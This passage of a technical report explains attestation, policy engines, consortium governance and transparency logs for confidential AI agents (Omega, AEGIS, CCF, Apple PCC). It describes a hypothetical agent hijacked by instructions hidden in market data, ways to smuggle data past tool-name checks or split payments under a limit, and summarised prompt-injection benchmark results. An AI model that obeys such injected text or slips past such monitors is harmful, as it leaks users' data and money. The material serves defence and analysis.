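allow_tools :- functionIs("market_data")
allow_a2a   :- endpointIs(analyst_id)
```

The first line lets the coordinator use only the "market_data" tool. The second lets it message only the analyst. Omega translates both lines into rules for Open Policy Agent, the policy engine that NovaFabric also uses.

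Suppose a customer lists her shares and asks whether to sell those in a shipping company. The coordinator's model requests market data, which the first line allows. The coordinator passes the data to the analyst, which the second line allows, and then returns a summary of the analysis to the customer.

Now suppose the market data contains a hidden instruction to email the customer's list of shares to a stranger, and the model follows it. The coordinator requests an email tool, but the tool's name doesn't match the first line, so the engine rejects the request and sends the coordinator an error message.

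The policy checks the name of the tool but not the contents of the call, so a hijacked coordinator could still send the customer's list to whoever runs the data service by putting it in a market-data query. Omega's policy language can prevent this with a rule that the query must look like a share symbol.

The language could also express the invoice agent's limit, roughly as follows:

```
allow_tools :- functionIs("pay") ∧
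               (le(argVal("amount"), 1000) ∨ userAllows("pay"))
```

The agent may pay if the amount is at most $1,000 or the user gives permission. The language can also cap the number of payments, but Bodea and colleagues list no function that adds up the amounts, so suppliers could still evade the $1,000 limit by splitting their bills.

### When the operator replaces the agent policy

Suppose the firm that operates the two financial agents has added the rule about share symbols. The rule blocks some legitimate queries, so on Monday night the firm registers a policy without it and doesn't tell its customers. A customer who asks the same question on Monday and Tuesday would receive these reports (the hashes are invented):

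| Part of the report | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware signature | Valid | Valid |
| Platform | Genuine Omega | Genuine Omega |
| Agents' code, model and adapters | 5d10… | 5d10… |
| Agent policy | 3f9a… | c27e… |
| User policy and question | 81b4… | 81b4… |

Tuesday's signature is valid because a genuine copy of Omega ran the new policy. A customer who sees only Tuesday's report has no reason to object to "c27e…". If she kept Monday's report, she can tell that the policy changed but not how. To know that Tuesday's policy is the wrong one, she needs a reference value from outside the firm's current files, such as the hash of the policy in her contract.

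Bodea and colleagues' mathematical proof of the protocol has the same requirement. They used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, and assumed an attacker who can read, change or drop any message on the network. Leaving out the timing and the part about secrecy, they proved that

$$\mathrm{AttD}(U,r,d,c_G) \wedge \mathrm{Req}(r,c_{\mathrm{app}}) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Exe}(d,r,c_G,c_{\mathrm{app}}).$$

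Here $\mathrm{AttD}$ means that user $U$ has checked the report and accepts $d$ as the result of request $r$ on a platform with configuration $c_G$. $\mathrm{Req}$ means that the request requires a particular combination $c_{\mathrm{app}}$ of code, model, data and agent policy. If both hold, then so does $\mathrm{Exe}$, which means that Omega computed the result with exactly that combination. The proof therefore assumes that the user knows which policy she requires.

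The user policy may protect the customer even if she doesn't compare hashes. Omega's compiled rules allow an action only if it meets every constraint. If that includes the constraints in both policies, the customer can put the rule about share symbols in her own policy, and it will apply even if the firm deletes it from its policy. A client of the bookkeeping company could likewise send its own limit of 1,000 dollars with each batch of invoices. The report contains the hash of the user policy, so the client could check that Omega received the right one.

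Omega has a command for registering an agent and its policy, but Bodea and colleagues do not describe a second approver for it. The Confidential Consortium Framework, covered in the next section, puts such changes to a vote.

### A log that exposes the restoration of an old copy

Omega logs when agents start and stop, the results they produce, the policy engine's decisions, and the requests agents send to the model, the tools and each other. Level 1 writes the log, so the agents can't alter it. The user receives the relevant entries with each result.

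The log is stored on an ordinary disk that the cloud's administrators control. Omega encrypts the entries so that any alteration is detectable, but an administrator could replace the whole log with an older copy. Suppose the log has 100 entries on Thursday and 120 on Friday, and the last 20 show the coordinator leaking a customer's list of shares. On Friday night an administrator restores Thursday's copy. Its 100 entries are all genuine and in the right order, so chaining the entries by hash would not reveal that the last 20 are missing.

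Omega numbers every log entry with a trusted counter that can only go up. After the restoration, the counter is at 120 but the newest entry is number 100, so Omega detects the mismatch when it reads the log. It can't recover the 20 missing entries, but the customer may still have the ones she received.

Omega protects the agents' long-term memory in the same way. If somebody reset the invoice agent's memory to Thursday's state, for example, the agent might pay Friday's invoices a second time.

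The counter has to be out of the administrator's reach, or he could reset it along with the disk. Bodea and colleagues cite several earlier designs for such counters but don't specify which one Omega uses. Omega also writes log entries in batches, so an administrator who shut down the machine at the right moment could probably destroy the latest entries before they reached the disk, and the counter might not reveal the loss.

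### Tests of an incomplete prototype

The prototype did not yet have the three privilege levels, so Bodea and colleagues ran their experiments without them and without the measured start-up. The results therefore show how well the policy engine makes decisions and how fast the system runs, but not whether a hijacked agent could reach the engine.

For the policy tests, Bodea and colleagues adapted MCPSecBench, a set of attacks on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They wrote their own attacks and used imitation tools that recorded whether the agent had done anything harmful. Each type of attack had 20 prompts, and the table gives averages over ten runs with the model GPT-OSS 120B.

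| Attack | Example | Success without a policy | Success with a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Email the user's secret keys to the attacker | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeated tool calls | Buy two guitars when the user wanted one | 90% | 0% |
| Access to a forbidden resource | Read a file that the agent's prompt forbids | 100% | 0% |
| Privilege escalation | Display the user's login details | 99.5% | 0% |
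| Altered action | Add 1,000 to a transfer of 125 dollars | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses |

Bodea and colleagues wrote each policy to stop an attack they already knew, which makes the zeros less impressive. A rule that allows one purchase will block the second, but it is harder to write the correct rule before anyone has thought of the attack. If an operator misspelled the tool's name in a rule that counts purchases, the count would probably stay at zero and the rule would never apply, yet the attestation would be valid. In the last row, the attack is stopped only if the user notices that the transfer is for 1,125 dollars.

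Even when the policy keeps an attacker from stealing anything, the attack can still stop the agent from completing its task. GPT-OSS made the right tool call in 99% of cases without an attack and in 71.2% when its context contained a malicious prompt. The policy raised this to 81%, since the error messages helped the model correct itself. The smallest model tested, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, fell from 76% to 18.3% under attack and recovered only to 27.3% with the policy.

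Omega started an agent in about 0.1 seconds, compared with 18 seconds when each agent had its own confidential virtual machine. It also used roughly a tenth of the memory and completed each turn of an agent's work 5% to 20% faster. Each turn took 36% longer on average than in ordinary containers, which offer no protection from the cloud provider. These times exclude the time spent calculating measurements. A policy check took 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a request to the model.

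The privilege levels should add very little to these times. Bodea and colleagues found that a switch between levels takes about 0.01 milliseconds. They counted three calls to Omega when an agent starts and two in each turn, with two switches per call. A task of ten turns would therefore need 46 switches, which would take about half a millisecond in total.

### What the user still has to trust

AMD and NVIDIA are the hardest parties to avoid trusting, because their signatures support all the other evidence. NVIDIA says it fuses a private signing key into each of its current Blackwell GPUs during manufacture, and that no software can read the key. Outsiders can't fully inspect how the protection works. When researchers examined it for *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), only one component was open source, and they had to infer how some of the others worked.

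The external registry is another trusted party because it supplies the agents, the models and the agent policy. Users without reference values depend on its honesty. Omega also assumes that a component keeps behaving as it did when it was measured. For example, Omega can identify the market-data service but can't verify that today's prices are right.

Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels (indirect clues, such as timing, that can reveal secrets to an attacker). This is a serious limitation for a system that treats the cloud operator as the adversary, because the operator's staff have physical access to the servers. Researchers with such access have broken attestation on some hardware, including Nvidia's GPUs, according to SecurityWeek.

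The vendors replied that their products are not meant to withstand such attacks. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, and Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In *SNPeek*, AMD took a similar position on a set of side channels, though its newer processors have some protection against them. AMD has sometimes done more than its stated scope requires, as in December 2025, when it released updates for a different flaw that also required physical access (AMD, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*).

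The server's location therefore affects how much clients can trust an attestation. If the bookkeeping company rents a server in a large data centre, its staff can't touch the hardware, and a physical attack would need help from someone at the cloud provider. If the company keeps the server in its office, its clients have to trust the company not to attack its own machine.

A flaw disclosed in April 2026 was worse for Omega because it required no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that the flaw let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports. Omega's threat model assumes such a host. *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the server maker Thomas-Krenn, cites an AMD bulletin on SEV-SNP from the same month and lists new firmware versions for the company's products.

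Firmware updates protect users only if their verifiers reject machines that lack the updates. A later list of fixes from AMD (2026) has a column for the version values that appear in SEV-SNP attestations. A verifier can require a minimum version, but somebody has to raise that minimum after each new flaw. A customer who checks only the policy's hash would keep accepting reports from a vulnerable machine.

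### Checking actions against the job: AEGIS

An agent can misbehave even when the right policy is in force, as the hijacked coordinator did with its market-data query. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that checks whether an agent's actions fit its assigned job. AEGIS is designed for supercomputers, where many researchers share the same machines and files. The main threat it addresses is an agent that has valid credentials but follows instructions an attacker has hidden in its data.

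In AEGIS, each job has a signed profile of permitted behaviour, which covers files, network addresses, tools, running time and the exchange of data with other agents. A monitoring program on each machine watches the agent's requests to the operating system. Once a second, it signs a summary of what the agent did and sends it to a central verifier, which compares the summary with the profile. AEGIS can slow the job down, withdraw its file access, suspend it or end it, depending on how serious the violation is.

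This partly answers Zou and colleagues' objection that policy engines check a tool's parameters but not what the tool does. Omega would detect only an agent's request to run a tool, whereas AEGIS could detect that tool opening a forbidden file on the same machine. The verifier also compares agents and raises an alert if one writes a file that another reads shortly afterwards, because the two may be secretly passing data between projects.

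Li and colleagues staged four types of attack three times each, and AEGIS detected every attack. The median delay was half a second, because they launched each attack halfway through a one-second interval. By then, the agents had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. A leak that small may be tolerable, but half a second is too late to stop a bank payment. Omega's engine blocks a forbidden payment before it happens.

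AEGIS raised no false alarms in a test with 42 legitimate actions, but that sample is small. Even if AEGIS wrongly flagged 7% of legitimate actions, it would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 42 independent ones. Detection also depends on the profile, since AEGIS ignores any harmful action that the profile permits. When Li and colleagues reduced the profile to a list of file paths, AEGIS detected none of the four attacks.

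AEGIS uses the word "attestation" more loosely than Omega, because its evidence comes from ordinary software and not from a TEE. Li and colleagues assume that the operating system, monitoring program and job scheduler are trustworthy, and the operator controls all three. AEGIS can therefore help an operator catch a hijacked agent, but it does not protect the operator's clients if the operator loosens the profile or edits the evidence.

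## Changing a service's code only by recorded vote: the Confidential Consortium Framework

Omega lets a customer detect that a firm has replaced its agent policy, but nobody outside the firm has to agree to the replacement. The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), open-source software from Microsoft, can require such agreement. It runs a service inside TEEs and changes the service's code only after the people who share control of it have voted. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a general system for organisations that want to compute on shared data without trusting one another or the cloud provider. One of its examples is a banking application that several financial institutions manage together. CCF is not an agent product, so anyone who wants to use it to govern an agent has to build that part.

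### Members, hosts and the constitution

A CCF service runs on several machines called nodes. Each node has its own TEE and keeps a copy of the service's ledger. Users send requests to the service, such as a transfer between two accounts. Members govern the service, and each member signs proposals and votes with a private key. Hosts, which CCF's documentation calls "operators", supply and run the machines. They need not be the company that operates the agent.

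The constitution is a JavaScript program that the members agree on before the service starts. Microsoft's *Governance* describes its four parts: the actions that members may propose, and three functions that check whether a proposal is well formed, decide from the votes whether it passes, and carry it out. The default constitution requires a strict majority, such as three votes out of four or three out of five. A CCF constitution can require votes from several companies, whereas NovaFabric's maker-checker needs two people from one company.

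### From a signed proposal to a running machine

Suppose the members want to install a new version of the service's code. They and the hosts go through these steps:

1. A member signs a proposal to add the new version's measurement to the list of approved versions.
2. The members examine the new version and sign their ballots. Proposing doesn't count as voting, so the proposer also needs to submit a ballot.
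3. The constitution recounts the votes after each ballot. When there are enough, the service adds the measurement to the list.
4. The ledger keeps the proposal, the ballots and the signatures in plain text, so anyone with a copy can see who voted for what.
5. A host starts a machine with the new version. The service verifies the machine's attestation and looks for its measurement on the list. If the measurement is there, the machine waits as "pending".
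6. The members vote to trust this machine. It then joins the service and receives the key to the encrypted part of the ledger.
7. The members vote to retire the old machines and to remove the old version from the list.

A ballot is a small program that reads the proposal and returns yes or no. Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal* includes a ballot template that returns yes only if the proposal has exactly the contents the member expects. This meets Jing's requirement that an approval apply to exact content. Under the default constitution, approving new code also cancels every other open proposal, so votes that members cast with the old code in mind can't take effect under the new code.

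Removing the old version is the last step in Microsoft's *Code Upgrade*, and members can easily forget it because the service already works without that step. Until they remove the old version, a host can start a machine that runs it, flaws included, and the machine will pass the measurement check. The machine would still need the vote in step 6, but members used to approving replacement machines may not look closely.

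If the service's application is written in JavaScript, its code is stored in the ledger, and members can replace it with a single vote without adding new machines. The measurement stays the same, so clients also have to check the ledger to detect the change.

### Receipts

A client can check one ledger entry without a copy of the whole ledger. CCF hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, is left. For a ledger with four entries, whose hashes are $h_1$ to $h_4$, the root is

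$$\mathrm{root} = H\big(H(h_1,h_2),\,H(h_3,h_4)\big).$$

The service signs the root at regular intervals. To prove that the third entry is in the ledger, it sends the client a receipt containing $h_4$, $H(h_1,h_2)$ and the signed root. The client hashes the third entry, combines the result with the two hashes and compares the outcome with the root. Each doubling of the ledger adds one hash to the receipt, so a receipt from a ledger with a million entries contains about 20 hashes. The client can check the receipt offline or pass it on to its bank.

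A receipt shows that the service recorded an entry at a certain position, but not that the entry is still in force. The receipt for a vote that set the invoice agent's limit at 1,000 dollars remains valid after a later vote raises the limit to 10,000. The client therefore has to ask for the current limit or look through the later entries.

The client also needs to know that it is looking at the ledger the agent uses. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, point out that two services can run the same genuine software, both pass attestation and still hold different ledgers. A company could show its clients one ledger while its agent used the other. Each CCF service has its own public key, so the client can tell the services apart if the agent's software truthfully reports which one it is using. Shiina and colleagues have users check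 over an attested connection which service the agent is using before they send any data.

### What the hosts can do alone

Hosts can start machines, propose that those machines join the service, and switch them off. Hosts who aren't members can't add members or users or change the service's code. Microsoft says the ban on code changes includes security patches. A replacement for a broken machine also has to wait for a vote.

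Hosts also control the disks, so they could replace the stored ledger with an older copy. Omega detects this with a counter. In CCF, a node that has crashed has to rejoin as a new node and catch up with the others rather than resume from its own disk, so an old copy on one machine does no harm while most of the others are running.

Howard and colleagues assume that hosts won't deliberately take the service down. A host who did could stop the invoice agent from paying anyone, but the clients would soon notice.

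Hosts have the most influence when a service starts. According to Microsoft's *5.x to 6.0 Migration Guide*, the first machine fills the list of approved values with its own. This is convenient if all the machines are alike, but it lets the host choose the first approved version. The members have to check that version, and the constitution the host has loaded, before they vote to open the service to users.

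### Five votes on a payment limit

In this invented case, the bookkeeping company, an association of its clients and an audit firm use a CCF service to govern the invoice agent's policy. The company and the association have two members each, and the audit firm has one. The policy sets the limit at 1,000 dollars, and changing it takes three of the five votes.

If members of the same organisation always vote together, any two organisations can raise the limit, but none can do so alone. The audit firm's single vote then counts as much as the association's two. Members may also vote differently from others in their organisation. Ten different groups of three could pass a proposal, and four of them contain one member from each organisation.

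Other rules and other distributions of seats give different results.

| Rule | Seats (company, association, audit firm) | Who can raise the limit | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 2, 2, 1 | Any two organisations | Any two organisations |
| Majority | 3, 1, 1 | The company alone | The company alone |
| Majority, with a veto for every member | 2, 2, 1 | Any three members, if nobody vetoes | Any member who votes in time |
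| At least one yes vote from each organisation | 2, 2, 1 | All three organisations together | Any organisation |

In the second row, the company can raise the limit to 10,000 whenever it likes. The ledger still records the vote, so clients can find out about the change, but they can't stop it. Howard and colleagues say that trusting individual members is unnecessary only if the consortium consists of multiple independent parties and has a suitable constitution. Three employees of one company are not independent of each other, and an audit firm that depends on the company's fees may not be very independent either.

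Even with two seats each, the clients can be outvoted by the company and the audit firm. CCF carries out a proposal as soon as it has enough votes, so the new limit might be in force before the clients hear about it or can veto it. The rule in the last row protects the clients better because no proposal passes until one of their members has voted yes, but the constitution would then have to record which organisation each member belongs to.

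Under majority rule, the company could gain control even if it starts with only two of the five seats. It could vote with the audit firm to admit two more of its employees as members. It would then hold four of seven votes, a majority without the audit firm.

Members can also replace the constitution by whatever vote the current one requires. Suppose the constitution requires all three organisations to approve a higher payment limit, but only a majority to approve a new constitution. The company and the audit firm could then adopt a constitution that lets them raise the limit without the third organisation's consent. They could also get around the limit with a code update, since Microsoft warns that new code can bypass the constitution's restrictions. Changes to the constitution, the membership and the code therefore need a rule at least as strict as the one that protects the payment limit.

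These votes protect only clients who can vote or have a representative who can. Other clients could still benefit from a public log of releases, as in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which the next section covers.

### Withholding the key from unapproved software

A vote in the ledger doesn't stop the company from running a different policy engine on another server. Key release makes doing so pointless, because a key service holds a secret that the work requires and gives it only to software with an approved measurement. If the secret is the password to a client's bank account, an unapproved engine can start but can't make payments from that account.

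Confidential containers on Microsoft's Azure cloud are a documented example. A container image is a package of a program and its files, built up in layers. Johnson, Volos and colleagues (2023), in *Parma*, describe how the system works:

1. The customer writes an execution policy, which lists everything the host may ask the virtual machine to do. It identifies each permitted image layer by a hash.
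2. When Azure starts the virtual machine, its software passes a hash of the execution policy to AMD's security processor. The processor includes the hash in every attestation report, in a field called "host data", and the hash stays fixed for as long as the machine runs.
3. A program inside the virtual machine enforces the execution policy. If the host supplies a layer whose hash is not on the list, the program refuses to load it.
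4. The security processor signs an attestation that contains the policy hash and the measurement of the virtual machine. A key service compares both with the values it expects and releases the key if they match.

The key service needs both the measurement and the policy hash, because a virtual machine with the right policy hash could contain an altered program that ignores the policy, which only the measurement would reveal. Azure's own software supplies the policy hash, so something inside the virtual machine also has to hash the policy it received and confirm that the two hashes match. Microsoft's *AMD SEV-SNP* specifies SHA-256, whose 256 bits exactly fill the host data field.

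An execution policy is separate from the agent's policy. If the bookkeeping company stores the approval limit in the container image, raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 changes the hash of a layer. The company then has to list the new layer in the execution policy, which changes the attested hash. As with other measurements, the attested hash doesn't cover a limit kept in a database.

The execution policy also restricts what the host can do after the machine has started. Someone who verifies the attestation therefore knows that the host can't add an unlisted container later, which an ordinary start-up measurement doesn't guarantee. Johnson and colleagues found that enforcing the policy slowed programs by less than 1%. The whole system, including the TEE, slowed a standard set of processor tests by 13% on average.

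Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* explains how Azure's key service can check details of an attestation against a rule before releasing a key. If an administrator at the bookkeeping company can edit that rule, he can add the hash of an unapproved version of the invoice agent and obtain the bank password for it. CCF prevents one administrator from making such a change for its own machines, because members vote on the list of accepted execution policies. For the invoice agent, the three organisations would have to write a CCF application that checks the agent's attestation in the same way before it releases the password.

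Shiina and colleagues have built a similar prototype, CORDE, a confidential AI service that records what it discloses about its users in a ledger built on CCF. The ledger service also holds the key to users' saved conversations. It releases the key only to AI software that has the approved measurement and is tied to the same ledger, so a modified version can't read old conversations.

A machine keeps the secrets released to it even after the members withdraw approval for its software. If it has the bank password, the bank has to issue a new one. The client, as the account holder, could tell the bank to issue passwords only to the key service, so that the company can't obtain a second one for the unapproved engine.

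### Emergency fixes and lost keys

Howard and colleagues measured CCF at about 65,000 writes a second on five machines, and Microsoft says that a code upgrade typically interrupts writes for a few seconds. Getting the members' approval takes much longer. If somebody finds a serious flaw in the policy engine on a Friday night, three of the five members have to read the patch and vote for it, and then vote for the machines that will run it. They don't have to be online at the same time, but an attacker may have the whole weekend to exploit the flaw.

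Microsoft's sample "operating member" constitution deals with this by letting a host who is also a member update the code and replace machines alone. Everyone then has to trust that host, because a patch can contain anything. Another option is to keep the previous version on the approved list, as Lit Protocol does in a separate system with four signers. Lit can return to a still-approved version without a vote, but forbidding a version takes two signatures. Going back helps only if the previous version doesn't have the same flaw.

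A better solution for the invoice agent would be to make the rules easier to tighten than to loosen. CCF constitutions can require different numbers of votes for different actions. The constitution could let any one member suspend payments or lower the limit, but still require the full vote for a patch or a higher limit. A member who misused this power could delay payments to suppliers but not steal the money.

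Members can also lose their keys. If three of the five do, no proposal can reach a majority, so the members can no longer change the policy or patch the code.

Lost keys matter even more after a disaster. If most of the machines fail at once, a host can restart the service from a saved copy of the ledger, but the members have to help decrypt the private part. CCF splits the necessary key into $n$ shares, one for each participating member. Any $k$ shares are enough to rebuild the key, and fewer reveal nothing about it. If each member has independently lost their share with probability $q$, recovery fails with probability

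$$P(\text{fail}) = \sum_{j=n-k+1}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, q^{j} (1-q)^{n-j}.$$

According to Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations*, $k$, the number of shares needed to rebuild the key, defaults to the initial number of members. With five members and a 5% chance that each has lost their share, recovery would fail about 23% of the time under that default, but only about 0.1% of the time with $k$ at 3. A lower $k$ also makes collusion easier, since any $k$ members with a copy of the ledger could rebuild the key and read the private data outside the TEEs. The record of votes is in plain text, so it remains readable even if too many shares are missing.

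A recovered service may lack the latest entries. If the members lowered the limit from 10,000 to 1,000 just before the failure, the service could return with the limit at 10,000, so they should check it before they let payments resume. The service also returns with a new public key, which clients can use to detect that a recovery has taken place.

### Use in AI services

There is no public evidence that any AI service uses CCF in production. Howard and colleagues name two Microsoft services that use it. Azure Confidential Ledger stores tamper-evident records, and Azure Managed CCF let customers run their own CCF applications. Microsoft named Calastone, an asset-management technology company, as a Managed CCF customer. Microsoft is now withdrawing Managed CCF and recommends Confidential Ledger instead. The open-source framework has continued and reached version 7.0, but a consortium that wants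 to vote on an agent's code now has to host and maintain CCF itself.

Microsoft's closest AI product is a confidential version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* describes a key service that releases keys only to machines that meet a published policy. Even if that service runs on CCF, the product doesn't count as production use, because Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, still listed it as a preview in *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (2026). He listed Confidential Ledger and confidential containers on Azure Container Instances as generally available. CORDE uses CCF for an AI service, but it is a research prototype. Some company may be running an agent on CCF without having announced it, but clients who don't know about the ledger can't check it.

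## Letting users refuse unpublished software: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

CCF's members can block a change, but a service with millions of users can't have each of them vote on every update. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) gives its users a more limited protection. PCC runs Apple's larger AI models in the cloud when a request is too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The device sends the request only to servers that can show they are running software Apple has listed in a public log. Apple can still change the software at any time, but it has to list the new version first.

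### How a device chooses a server

A language model can't practically work on an encrypted request, so at some point a server has to decrypt it. In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the announcement from June 2024, the company describes how the device checks a server before trusting it with the data:

1. The device contacts Apple's load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, and receives a small group of servers that are probably ready.
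2. Each server provides an attestation with the measurements of its code. It also has a certificate that Apple issued for a key in the server's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor.
3. The device checks the certificate and looks for a release in the public log that matches the measurements.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that passed both checks can read it.
5. One of these servers decrypts the request, answers it and deletes the data.

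If Apple installed an unlisted software version on a server, the server might still start, but no device would encrypt a request for it. Devices check the version automatically, which also protects people who have never heard of attestation. Omega's customers, by contrast, have to find a reference value and compare it themselves, and xAI's published prompts had no verifiable link to the running system.

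The program that makes these checks also comes from Apple, which could weaken them in an update. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on a Mac and an iPhone and confirmed that both use the PCC protocol. They had to study the compiled programs because Apple publishes only part of the source code and its builds aren't reproducible, so nobody outside Apple can compile the source and confirm that the result matches what Apple ships.

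### Removing the administrator's access

Administrators usually maintain servers through a remote shell, a program that lets them type commands from another computer. Apple warns that an administrator backing up data during an outage could accidentally copy users' requests, and that criminals who stole an administrator's login could copy them deliberately. A shell could also weaken the attestation, because an administrator might alter the system after the device had checked it.

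PCC servers therefore have no remote shell and no interactive debugger. Each server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for it, and can't load other code while running. Only predefined records and metrics can leave a server. Its disk gets new random encryption keys at every restart, which makes anything written earlier unreadable.

Jonathan Mortensen, whose company sells a similar service, explains in AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute* that if a company only forbids administrators to log in, somebody can break the rule because the login program is still there, whereas removing the program takes away the ability to log in. On AgentCore, by contrast, an IAM administrator can grant themselves any permission they lack.

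This design gives Apple's engineers fewer ways to find out why a server is failing. Mortensen adds that a company copying it would struggle to bill customers by usage, because it couldn't link requests to people.

### Why nobody should be able to pick the server

Someone with physical access might still compromise a single server. The damage then depends on whether they can choose whose requests it receives. If they can, one server is enough to read everything that a particular journalist sends to PCC. Apple tries to prevent this by hiding who sent each request:

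- A relay run by another company forwards the request, so Apple's servers don't see the device's internet address.
- The device presents a single-use token to show that it may use the service. Apple signs these tokens without seeing them, a technique called a blind signature, so it shouldn't be able to tell which device a token came from.
- The load balancer picks the group of servers without knowing whose device is asking.

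Suppose Apple had 5,000 servers and each device encrypted its request for ten of them, chosen at random. Someone who controlled one server could decrypt at most 0.2% of requests. A person who sent 20 requests a day would have about a 4% chance each day of encrypting at least one of them for that server. Over a year, the attacker might decrypt at least one request from almost every such user, but couldn't target a particular person.

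Hiding the sender also makes it harder to give an auditor special treatment, which Cai and colleagues warned a dishonest provider could do.

Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's servers checked the tokens less strictly than its documentation says. A "one-time" token worked between two and five times, and tokens from one Mac worked on another. Each token also comes with a random value that could reveal which requests came from the same device. Only the server processing the request receives all three pieces of data needed to link requests this way, so the risk is greatest if someone has compromised that server.

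### A transparency log with four entries

The device's check gives users little protection if Apple can briefly add a release to the log and then delete it. Transparency logs make such deletions detectable. Google's *Transparent Logging* identifies their original application as Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. The example below uses the same basic design, though Apple's log is more elaborate.

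Suppose the log lists four software releases. The operator hashes each entry and then hashes the results in pairs, as CCF does with its ledger. Vega's *Transparency log*, the documentation for a cache of software packages, gives the standard rule. It puts a 0 in front of an entry and a 1 in front of a pair, which prevents anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry:

$$h_i = H(0 \,\|\, \mathrm{release}_i), \qquad h_{12} = H(1 \,\|\, h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(1 \,\|\, h_3 \,\|\, h_4)$$

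$$R_4 = H(1 \,\|\, h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$$

The symbol $\|$ means that the operator joins the items before hashing them. $R_4$ is the root, which the operator signs.

Suppose a server reports that it is running release 2. The operator sends the device $h_1$, $h_{34}$ and the signed root. The device uses this proof of inclusion to check that release 2 is in the log, just as a client checks a CCF receipt. To pass this check with an unlisted release, an operator would need to find hashes that lead from it to the same root, which is practically impossible.

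A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose a researcher saved the root on Monday, when the log contained only releases 1 and 2. By Friday, Apple has added releases 3 and 4. It may also have deleted release 2 because that release exposed users' data.

| Log | Releases | Root |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1, 2 | $R_2 = h_{12}$ |
| Friday, nothing deleted | 1, 2, 3, 4 | $H(1 \,\|\, h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$ |
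| Friday, release 2 deleted | 1, 3, 4 | $H(1 \,\|\, h_{13} \,\|\, h_4)$ |

If Apple hasn't deleted anything, it sends the researcher $h_{34}$. She joins it to the root she saved on Monday, hashes the pair and gets Friday's root. If Apple has deleted release 2, it needs some value $z$ for which

$$H(1 \,\|\, R_2 \,\|\, z) = H(1 \,\|\, h_{13} \,\|\, h_4).$$

The two hashes can match only if $R_2$ equals $h_{13}$, but $R_2$ is the hash of releases 1 and 2, while $h_{13}$ is the hash of releases 1 and 3. Apple therefore can't produce a valid proof, and the researcher knows that Apple has rewritten the log. Someone who first looked at the log on Friday would have no older root to compare and wouldn't notice the change.

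An operator could also keep two logs, showing one user's device a log whose fourth entry is a release that records requests and showing researchers a log with a harmless fourth entry. Each log would pass every proof of inclusion and consistency. Someone could detect the deception only by comparing the two signed roots, because an honest operator never signs two different roots for a log of four entries. Apple's own rules for website-certificate logs forbid operators from showing conflicting versions to different people.

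Because comparing roots by hand would be tedious, some logs use witnesses, independent parties that sign a root only after checking that it is consistent with the last one they saw. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often forget one of the necessary checks and assume the log is already verified. It also distinguishes checking that the operator is honest from checking that the entries are safe, which requires someone to read the software.

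According to Dittmar and colleagues, PCC users can review on their own devices which software the cloud servers were running. A user could give that record to a researcher, who could look for the same releases in the public log.

### What researchers can inspect

Apple promises to publish the software image of every production release within 90 days of listing it in the log, or sooner if it has already released the relevant software updates. Devices will accept a release as soon as it is in the log, so a harmful version could run for up to 90 days before anyone outside Apple could read it. Apple couldn't then publish a cleaned-up image instead, because that image's hash wouldn't match the one in the log.

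In October 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced the main tools for this work. The Virtual Research Environment runs PCC's server software in a virtual machine on a Mac. Researchers can download each release, check the log's consistency, and modify the software to see how it responds. Apple also published a Security Guide and the source code of selected components, including the on-device program that enforces the log check.

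Apple pays people who find flaws in PCC up to $1 million for a remote attack that lets the attacker run any code with any privileges. It pays up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover, and up to $50,000 for accidental disclosure caused by a faulty configuration. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that a researcher received $150,000 for a flaw in PCC.

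### Trail of Bits' reservations

The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the design in the week Apple announced it, before Apple had released any code. The firm's review, *PCC*, calls the design's conventional security excellent but raises several doubts about using the design for AI, some of which Apple has answered.

| Concern in 2024 | Position since then |
|---|---|
| Apple effectively owns the attestation keys | Apple has commissioned an outside examination of how it prepares servers, but it still decides which software they may run |
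| Apple might release little code, and researchers might have to reverse-engineer it | Apple has released software images and some source code, but its builds aren't reproducible |
| Nobody outside knew what the restricted logs would record | Apple has published the source code of the program that filters them |
| Apple might one day use PCC to train models | Apple promises to use requests only to answer them, but attestation alone can't prove this |
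| Apple's own graphics processors might have undiscovered flaws | Some newer workloads run on NVIDIA's processors |

The first concern is the most serious for anyone who doesn't trust Apple. If Apple certified a false server, devices would accept its attestation. Apple guards against this with a form of separation of duties. Before a server gets its certificate, several Apple teams compare records from independent sources while an outside observer watches. Apple later commissioned an independent examination of whether its controls over this process worked in practice.

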